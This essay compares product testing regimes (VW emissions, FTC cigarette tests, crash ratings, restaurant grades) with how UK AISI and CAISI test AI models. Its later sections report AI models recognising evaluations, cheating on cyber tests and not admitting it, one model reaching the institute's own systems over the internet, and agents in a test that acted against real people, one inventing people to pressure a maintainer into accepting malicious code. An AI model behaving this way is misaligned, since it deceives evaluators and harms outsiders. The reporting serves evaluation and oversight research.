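The FTC asked for comments on compensation during the Barclay dispute. The American Cancer Society and the American Lung Association wanted research into how much smokers actually took in, followed by a better test. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds replied that compensation was irrelevant to the method. The FTC did not change the test, which was defensible at the time because lung cancer deaths seemed to have fallen and lower tar might have been the cause.

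In 1987 the FTC closed its laboratory, mainly because of the cost. The Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, took over most of the testing in its own laboratory. The companies had to send the results to the FTC, which went on publishing them. An FTC contractor made unannounced inspections of the laboratory and checked the data for consistency. The official test had become a supervised disclosure by the makers. The figures were misleading because of the test method, though, not because the industry ran the tests. Its laboratory could follow the method perfectly and still give smokers a poor idea of what they inhaled.

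By the 1990s the FTC doubted its own test method. The National Cancer Institute held an expert conference at the FTC's request in 1994, and the FTC proposed changes to the test in 1997. The cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, and public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. In 2001 a national panel of scientists found no evidence in deaths from smoking-related disease that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. By then the FTC had warned consumers not to rely on the ratings, but advertisements still quoted them "per FTC Method".

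The FTC finally withdrew its 1966 guidance on 26 November 2008 (Federal Register, 2008). Of the 36 comments it had received on the plan, 27 were in favour, but all four major US cigarette makers objected. They argued that smokers needed one standard test, and Philip Morris predicted another tar derby without it. Their argument assumed that the standard figures helped people choose, but the FTC concluded that they did not and called them "confusing at best". It also rejected the companies' suggestion of adding a disclaimer. Companies could still state tar and nicotine yields if they did so truthfully, but could no longer imply that the FTC endorsed the test.

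FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz added that tobacco companies had done research decades earlier indicating that lower ratings did not mean less smoke, and had never presented it to the agency. The FTC was poorly placed to discover this itself because, by its own account, it lacked the scientific expertise to design cigarette tests. It had long urged Congress to give the job to a health agency.

### Why the two cases needed different repairs

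VW's cars recognised the laboratory test and behaved differently during it. Most cigarettes burned no differently in the test, but the machine drew smoke on a fixed schedule, so its figures did not measure what smokers would inhale, which is what they wanted to know. Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. If the FTC had bought cigarettes anonymously from shops and tested them in secret, it would have obtained the same misleading figures. The EPA could have designed a far more realistic laboratory cycle, but VW could have programmed its cars to recognise that one too.

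Some products fall in between. Barclay's cigarette filter worked on the smoking machine but not in a smoker's mouth, whether or not its designers intended that. The Toyota RAV4 tested in the laboratory was the same car that customers bought, but it was stronger on the side that US insurers crash-tested.

In both main cases, the decisive evidence came from products in ordinary use. Researchers measured diesel exhaust on public roads, and others studied how people smoked and what smokers died of. One small contract was enough to collect the emissions evidence, but the harm from smoking takes decades to appear.

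### AI models that recognise tests or cheat on them

An AI model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or it could sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a dangerous task. In April 2026 the UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. VW's software was a fraud because it behaved differently under test, and the OpenClaw exercise did not show that an agent would do the same. But it did show that an agent can work out who is testing it, so testers can no longer assume that a model takes an evaluation for ordinary use. UK AISI had already published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December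 2025.

Cheating distorts results in the other direction, by making a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that the institute had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. These evaluations give a model a hacking task and rules about what it may touch. The institute counted a model as cheating if it broke those rules or took a shortcut outside the task to reach the goal. According to CyberScoop, the models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic. All five tried to cheat without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

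An AI monitor searched the records of the runs for cheating. It can miss cases, so the institute treats its counts as minimum figures. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, so the institute suspects that details of training matter more than ability. Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

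In one case, the institute set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually used a service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's own testing systems in search of the answer. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A carmaker's laboratory does not face this risk when it tests a car.

The comparison with VW is limited because VW wrote its software to deceive regulators, whereas UK AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. The EPA similarly recognizes that some carmakers' defeat devices result from bad design rather than fraud. Intent matters for punishment, but a score reached by a shortcut is wrong whether or not the model meant to deceive. Such a score exaggerates the danger if the test measures a dangerous ability, and it would lead to disappointment for a buyer looking for a capable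 model.

UK AISI says that its staff read the records behind every capability result it publishes and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It expects this work to get harder as models improve. CAISI, the US centre, found the same problem and, according to NIST, built a tool to search its old test records for cheating. Such checking takes time and can come too late to save a result. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

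### How much computing to allow

The closest AI counterpart to the smoking machine's fixed puff is the computing budget. Testers usually stop an AI agent after it has used a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps tests affordable and results comparable, as the UK AISI acknowledges. The FTC defended its standard puff on similar grounds. But people outside the laboratory can let a model use more tokens than the testers did, just as smokers could take bigger puffs than the machine.

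UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, shows how large the effect can be. The institute ran models on the same tasks with a range of token budgets and estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On its cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate for the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished on a budget below 30 million tokens.

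Under a low token limit, models fail long tasks first because those tasks need more computing. The limit also hides part of the progress from one model to the next, because newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

When the ability is dangerous, this error is more worrying than inflated scores because it makes a model look safer than it is. UK AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and report a curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a minimum. Cost is an obstacle because the most informative runs may be the most expensive, so the institute is looking for ways to predict their results from cheaper runs. Some tests don't need larger budgets. On HealthBench, a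 set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

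## Studies of whether published results change products and choices

Testing a model at several computing budgets makes the result more accurate, but the result makes people safer only if someone acts on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 policies that force companies or public bodies to reveal specific facts, such as the fat in a packet of biscuits or a school's exam results. They describe an "action cycle" that every such policy has to complete. People must notice the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company must then notice the change in its customers' behaviour, work out the reason and improve the product.

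The cycle of disclosure, consumer choice and company response can break at any point. Few people go looking for safety data, so it has to reach them when and where they choose, in a form they can understand quickly. A letter grade in a restaurant window does this, but the reports that American water companies send their customers use technical terms and can be a year out of date. Companies may also misunderstand why sales change. A food manufacturer may blame a rival's advertising when sales of a sugary cereal fall. A carmaker that correctly understands why its sales fell may still need three or four years to redesign the car. Companies can also improve a published figure without improving what it measures, as some factories did when they reported less pollution after changing how they estimated it.

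Supporters of published ratings often merge three separate claims: that the ratings predict harm, that buyers use them, and that publishing them caused makers to improve. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. A rating could predict deaths perfectly even if every buyer ignored it, and makers could improve for reasons unrelated to it.

### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

Comparing death rates between car models is a poor way to check a crash test, because their drivers differ so much. In the late 1980s the Corvette had almost nine times as many deaths per registered car as the Volvo 740 and 760, mostly because of who drove it and how. Adjusting for age and sex doesn't solve this. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's adjusted death rate was about a third higher.

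In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (1994) avoided the problem by looking only at head-on collisions between two cars. Once the cars hit each other, it hardly matters which driver had been careful. Kahane found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had crash-tested both models or near-identical ones. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect in each group of cars.

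In 125 of the collisions, one car had scored worse than 56 on chest deceleration, measured in multiples of gravity, and the other had scored 56 or better. The worse-scoring cars had 80 driver deaths where Kahane expected 68.2, and the better-scoring cars had 74 where he expected 77.6. The reduction in risk for the better-scoring cars was therefore

1 − (74 / 80) / (77.6 / 68.2) = 19%

A composite of the head, chest and thigh scores gave 26%. That figure is probably too high, because Kahane chose the composite's weights to fit these same collisions, and the cut-off of 56 because it gave the largest difference in a sample of about that size. But every reasonable cut-off he tried gave a difference in the same direction, and his overall estimate of 15% to 25% seems fair. The force on the thighs predicted deaths about as well as the other scores, although leg injuries rarely kill. Kahane could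 not fully explain this, but noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measure.

He found no significant difference in risk between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones. The test identified bad cars well, which is less useful now that nearly every car earns four or five stars.

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, used a similar method on Swedish police reports from 1994 to early 2000. For each star rating, they compared injuries to drivers of the rated cars with injuries to the drivers they collided with:

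risk ratio = (both drivers injured + only the rated car's driver injured) / (both drivers injured + only the other driver injured)

For three-star cars and serious or fatal injuries, the ratio was (68 + 59) / (68 + 140), or 0.61. Some of that advantage came from weight, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changed the risk by 7% and used this to remove the effect of weight, which a crash test against a fixed barrier doesn't measure.

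| Euro NCAP rating | Collisions with a serious or fatal injury | Risk ratio | Risk ratio without the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall's main finding is that three- and four-star cars were about 30% safer than the rest. After adjustment for car weight, the advantage over two-star cars falls to about 16% for three stars and 21% for four, and the four-star figure is based on only 59 collisions. Minor injuries, which include some neck injuries with lasting effects, did not differ by star rating. They also warn that a maker that takes safety seriously will tend to do well in the tests anyway, so a car designed only to score well might not protect people on the road.

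A later study, *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP*, reports that pedestrians hit by cars with medium pedestrian scores had a 17% to 38% lower risk of serious consequences than those hit by cars with low scores, depending on how severe an impairment the researchers counted. The difference was significant only where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, and there were too few high-scoring cars to study.

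The American insurers' ratings show the same pattern less consistently. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that drivers of vehicles rated good generally died less often than drivers of those rated poor, but death rates for the two middle ratings did not always fall in between. In *Highway Safety*, Congress's auditors at GAO found a significant link between NHTSA's predicted injuries and actual death rates, but questioned whether repeated tests of the same car would give consistent results.

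The evidence that crash ratings predict harm is therefore strong for groups of cars, at least in the kind of crash the test imitates, but weak for individual models. It also took years to collect, because so few Americans wore seat belts. NHTSA began its tests in 1979, but Kahane did not have enough suitable crashes until 1993. A similar check on AI evaluations would need records of real incidents linked to named AI models, and the British government has so far promised only to look at how companies might report such incidents.

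### What diners did with hygiene grades

Neither Kahane nor Lie and Tingvall studied car sales, so their results can't show whether anyone chose a car because of its star rating. Carmakers advertise good ratings, which suggests that they expect buyers to care, but this is indirect evidence. Researchers have measured customers' reactions more directly in restaurants.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring the kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie matched the inspections with confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did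 not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B.

Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display the card, and inspection scores there rose by almost as much as where display was compulsory. A standard format may therefore matter more than requiring display. But most of these cities made display compulsory within a year, and Jin and Leslie acknowledge that restaurants may have expected this.

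Where people see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which began showing the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A special alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. These figures measure intentions rather than sales, but both studies found that customers respond to a simple warning shown while they are choosing.

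That is good evidence that buyers use ratings of this kind when switching is easy and they could get sick themselves. It is weaker evidence about complicated products. According to Fung and colleagues, patients made little use of published death rates for heart surgery, and workers understood only about 60% of the safety sheets on chemicals they handled.

### Did the grades prevent food poisoning?

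Jin and Leslie also found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so they looked at hospital admissions, which leniency can't reduce. They reported that the grades had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

This became one of the most influential findings on the effects of publication, and Fung and colleagues relied on it when they rated the Los Angeles grades "highly effective". But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that the fall in admissions had another cause. They had planned to use hospital admissions in a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but the numbers varied too much to detect even a 20% effect, so they went back to the Los Angeles result to see why it had been so clear.

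Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports back to 1964. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the grades. Its main source was apparently a single large egg ranch. Egg producers then tightened their safety practices, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. They fell just as steeply in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants at all:

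| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so it had no similar fall afterwards. Including it in the comparison made the drop in Los Angeles look exceptional. As a check, Ho and colleagues reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced new grades in 1998. They found an effect of about the same size there, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

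The statistical model had a separate problem. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, since restaurant hygiene should not affect them. The idea was to calculate

effect of grades = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

But their model assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions actually fell by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale (about 17%), while other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. The model used a single change of −0.05 for both, which made Los Angeles look unusual in both categories and produced an apparent effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%. When Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ, the effect was 0.02, statistically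 indistinguishable from zero.

Correcting the model alone still leaves a reduction of about 18% where display was compulsory, using the rest of California as the comparison and the original list of illnesses. The reduction shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant when the list includes campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original analysis left out.

In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but found it pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. Spillovers also can't explain why salmonella began falling before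 1998, so the outbreak explains the decline much better.

This doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader say that the improved methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that inspectors had become more lenient, so without those data it is again unclear how much cleaner the kitchens became. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and colleagues run, notes some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time.

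Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades between the publication of the original paper and 2019. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Whether publication made cars safer

Cars improved after NHTSA started publishing its test results. Kahane classed 49% of cars from model years 1979 to 1982 as poor on his composite score, but only 9% of those from 1987 to 1991. Belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24% between the same two groups. Kahane did not credit the ratings with all of this, because NHTSA had also begun to require automatic protection, such as airbags. He calls that rule "another important stimulus". His study did not compare these cars with similar ones sold without published ratings, so it can't show how much the ratings and the rule each contributed.

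The evidence on rollover ratings has the same weakness, although the improvement came faster. Congress ordered the ratings in 2000, after accidents involving Firestone tyres and top-heavy sport utility vehicles (SUVs) killed 271 people. Fung and colleagues report that 30 models got one or two stars in 2001 and only one got four. By 2005 only one model got as few as two stars, and 24 got four. Over the same period, the share of new vehicles with electronic stability control rose from under 5% to 20%. But the deaths had been national news, and carmakers also faced lawsuits. NHTSA also added a driving manoeuvre to the test in 2004, so the 2001 and 2005 scores are not strictly comparable.

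Better evidence comes from the insurers' small-overlap crash test, after which some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the insurers tested. Neither the law nor a general interest in safety would explain that, so the published ratings very probably caused the changes. There is therefore fairly good evidence that publishing results causes makers to change the features that testers measure, but much weaker evidence that it has reduced deaths or illness overall.

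### Who would act on the results for an AI model

The action cycle can work even when the people who use the published information are not buying the product. American banks must publish data on whom they lend to. Few mortgage applicants look at the data, but community groups use it to object when a bank needs regulators' approval for a merger. Fung and colleagues rate this policy highly effective because the groups have time to read the data and can object when the bank has a lot to lose.

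Companies are the most obvious buyers of AI models, and they can switch suppliers more easily than a family can replace its car. They have reason to care whether a model makes mistakes or leaks their data, but much less reason to care whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, since the harm would fall on someone else. A company might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards if it refused fewer legitimate requests. Pedestrian safety ratings for cars have a similar problem, because they measure protection for people other than the buyer.

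Governments also buy AI, and they have to deal with the consequences of an attack, so they have more reason than other buyers to look at the safeguards. A ministry could require a minimum test result in its contracts, as some buyers of face recognition software already do with NIST's evaluations. This would work best on developers that want government business, and it would not affect someone who downloads an open-weight model for free.

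Insurers could fund tests of AI models, as American car insurers fund crash tests. An insurer covering losses from AI would gain from safer models, but it would need to know which test results predict claims. Learning that takes years of data, and developers replace models within months. An insurer also has no financial interest in preventing losses above its policy limit, which a catastrophe could far exceed.

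Legislators can act on a published result before customers change what they buy. Carmakers had lobbied for a generation against a safety standard for rollovers. Fung and colleagues argue that the star ratings helped end this lobbying, because carmakers had started fitting stability control voluntarily and so had less reason to resist a standard. In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write one.

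## What AI institutes have published, model by model

Legislators would need test results for particular models to write a similar standard for AI, as Congress had for particular cars. AI institutes have published some. How much detail they give depends partly on how they got access to the model.

### Closed models tested by agreement

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published two joint reports on closed models, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and one on OpenAI's o1 (18 December). UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists both as "pre-deployment" evaluations. The institutes tested the models before release but published the results only after customers had started using them.

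For the closed models that UK AISI reported on in 2026, the order of events is less clear:

| Model | When the institute tested it | When the institute published its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Before release | 19 November 2024, after release |
| o1 | Before release | 18 December 2024, after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | April 2026, after Anthropic announced the model |
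| GPT-5.5 | Unclear | 30 April 2026, after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | 28 September 2026, 25 days after release |

UK AISI must have tested Astra before release, because OpenAI published some of the institute's findings on the day the model came out. Mythos Preview is harder to classify as tested before or after release, because Anthropic announced it on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Willison (2026) contrasts this with GPT-5.5 in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*. UK AISI's list also includes a November 2025 post on tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, so it has tested at least one other closed model before release and reported on it by name.

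UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

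UK AISI cautioned that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because its practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Scores were also still rising when attempts reached the 100-million-token limit. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

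The report covers only hacking, with no results on biology or on how well Anthropic's safeguards hold up. It also omits the test dates and the terms on which Anthropic provided the model. Its scores soon went out of date. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Because both versions had the same product name, a reader could easily have quoted the wrong result.

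The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview and was the second model to finish the company network attack. Readers could see that two developers had reached a similar level within weeks of each other because the institute had named both models and given them the same test. UK AISI had estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend.

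### More than 30 models without names

UK AISI had taken a different approach in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose stated aim was to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The report mostly compares models with people. For example, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models first beat these experts in 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts.

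One study in the report compared people without scientific training who used frontier models with those who used only the internet. The model users' odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their success rate was higher by a smaller factor than their odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), that group's odds would be 0.25. The model users' odds would then be 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. People who can write a feasible plan may still be unable to carry out the experiment.

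The institute left out the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and warned that it may have underestimated what the models can do. Many of its charts show only the best score so far, so the line stays flat when a new model does worse than its predecessor. That's a reasonable way to show how fast the technology is moving, but the charts wouldn't show whether one developer's models had become less safe while another's improved. Pooling results presumably also made it easier to publish findings from tests that developers had allowed in confidence.

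### CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models

CAISI's fullest reports are about open-weight models from China. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with leading US models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that December and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

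The July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 covers the most ground. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and deals with ability, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. These are some of the ability scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
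| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag tasks) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The tests in the last two rows have become too easy to separate the models, so they don't show that GLM-5.2 has caught up. Their questions are also public, whereas CAISI keeps PortBench private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

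The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). It did not refuse any of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack but had no openly malicious wording. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

CAISI explains the limits of these tests. It recorded whether the model answered sensitive biology questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. It ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, and CAISI did not test such a version. The report omits the private test questions. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also disclosed that its maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without a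 prompt that Z.ai recommends.

### Turning test scores into months

CAISI sums up many benchmarks as a single lag in time. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory and treats the models as students sitting an exam. Every task has a difficulty and every model an ability, and a computer finds the values that best fit the record of passes and failures. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten, so

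chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((task difficulty − model ability) / 400))

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, the models would succeed about 50%, 76% and 93% of the time, respectively.

CAISI converts points to months by finding when US models had the same ability. Suppose the best US model had 700 points in January and the frontier then rose by 50 points a month, reaching 800 in March and 900 in May (these numbers are invented). A Chinese model released in November would be eight months behind if it had 800 points and six months behind if it had 900. CAISI's actual estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months, because the model's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

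The estimate depends heavily on the tasks included. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released only two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Someone still had to decide, though, that hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and maths should each count for a fifth of the total.

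A single ability score also cannot show that a model is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. GPT-5.5, for example, beat Mythos Preview at capture-the-flag tasks but did much worse on ExploitBench. Token limits could affect the estimate too. CAISI capped several of its longer tests at a million tokens or less, counting the text a model reads at a reduced rate. UK AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger budget, so a low cap may make the gap between leading and trailing models look smaller than it is.

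### Kimi K3, tested before anyone could download it

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before outsiders could download the model. The two institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI had intended to wait for the parameters before testing Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models.

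The result was a faster but thinner report. CAISI's overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the institutes warned that it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They also ran The Last Ones, with the same limit of 100 million tokens that UK AISI had used in April, so readers can put the two reports together:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
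|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from a one-step difference, but a gap of about five months falls within UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months for other open-weight models. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite the safeguards.

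The reports also contain small inconsistencies. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own July report, but the joint report lists 24% without explaining the change. The difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The ranking probably still holds, but a score can change this much within two weeks at the same agency, which matters to anyone planning to write a precise score into a law or a contract.

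### Whether permission explains the American record

Since o1, every US report on a particular model or company has been about a Chinese one. The obvious explanation is access, since CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model it can download. The Kimi K3 report fits this explanation, because the institutes had less access to that model and published less about it.

Institutes can publish results for models they needed permission to test. The 2024 joint reports described closed American models of this kind, and UK AISI, which relies on the same developers, has continued to name their models. CAISI also published the scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 shown above, in an appendix to a report about GLM-5.2. It obtained those scores with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. The same report has no safeguard results for Mythos Preview and covers the other two models' safeguards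 only in the form available to the public.

CAISI could have written a full report on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without asking anyone. Its publication list has no separate study of the model, which appears as a comparison in the report on Kimi K2 Thinking. If access alone explained which models CAISI reports on, American open-weight models should have received the same treatment as Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models explains the choice at least as well. One American model is weak evidence, though, and gpt-oss was less capable than the leading models, so CAISI may just have had more urgent work.

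The instruction has also influenced what CAISI measures. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI tested how often the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions (about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English) and counted its downloads. Neither measurement has much to do with conventional safety testing. But CAISI has also published findings favorable to the models it tests. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

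The published reports are also only a small part of CAISI's work. In May 2026, the centre announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. By the end of that month, it had published five reports under its various names: the two joint ones from 2024, the first DeepSeek study, and those on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They covered seven models. If each model counts as one evaluation, the reports covered fewer than one in five. The comparison is rough, because a single model can go through several evaluations and one report can draw on all of them. Since 2024, the centre has published no report devoted to a model that it tested before release.

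The series on Chinese models continued after the reported order in June to stop publishing. Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July, and NIST also lists a page about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

### UK AISI reports its own failure

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure on 4 August.

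In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute put much of the blame on its own choices. It had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full ability. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, although it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models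 and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some warning, because only a week before the discovery it had published the case of a model that used the open internet to look for an answer.

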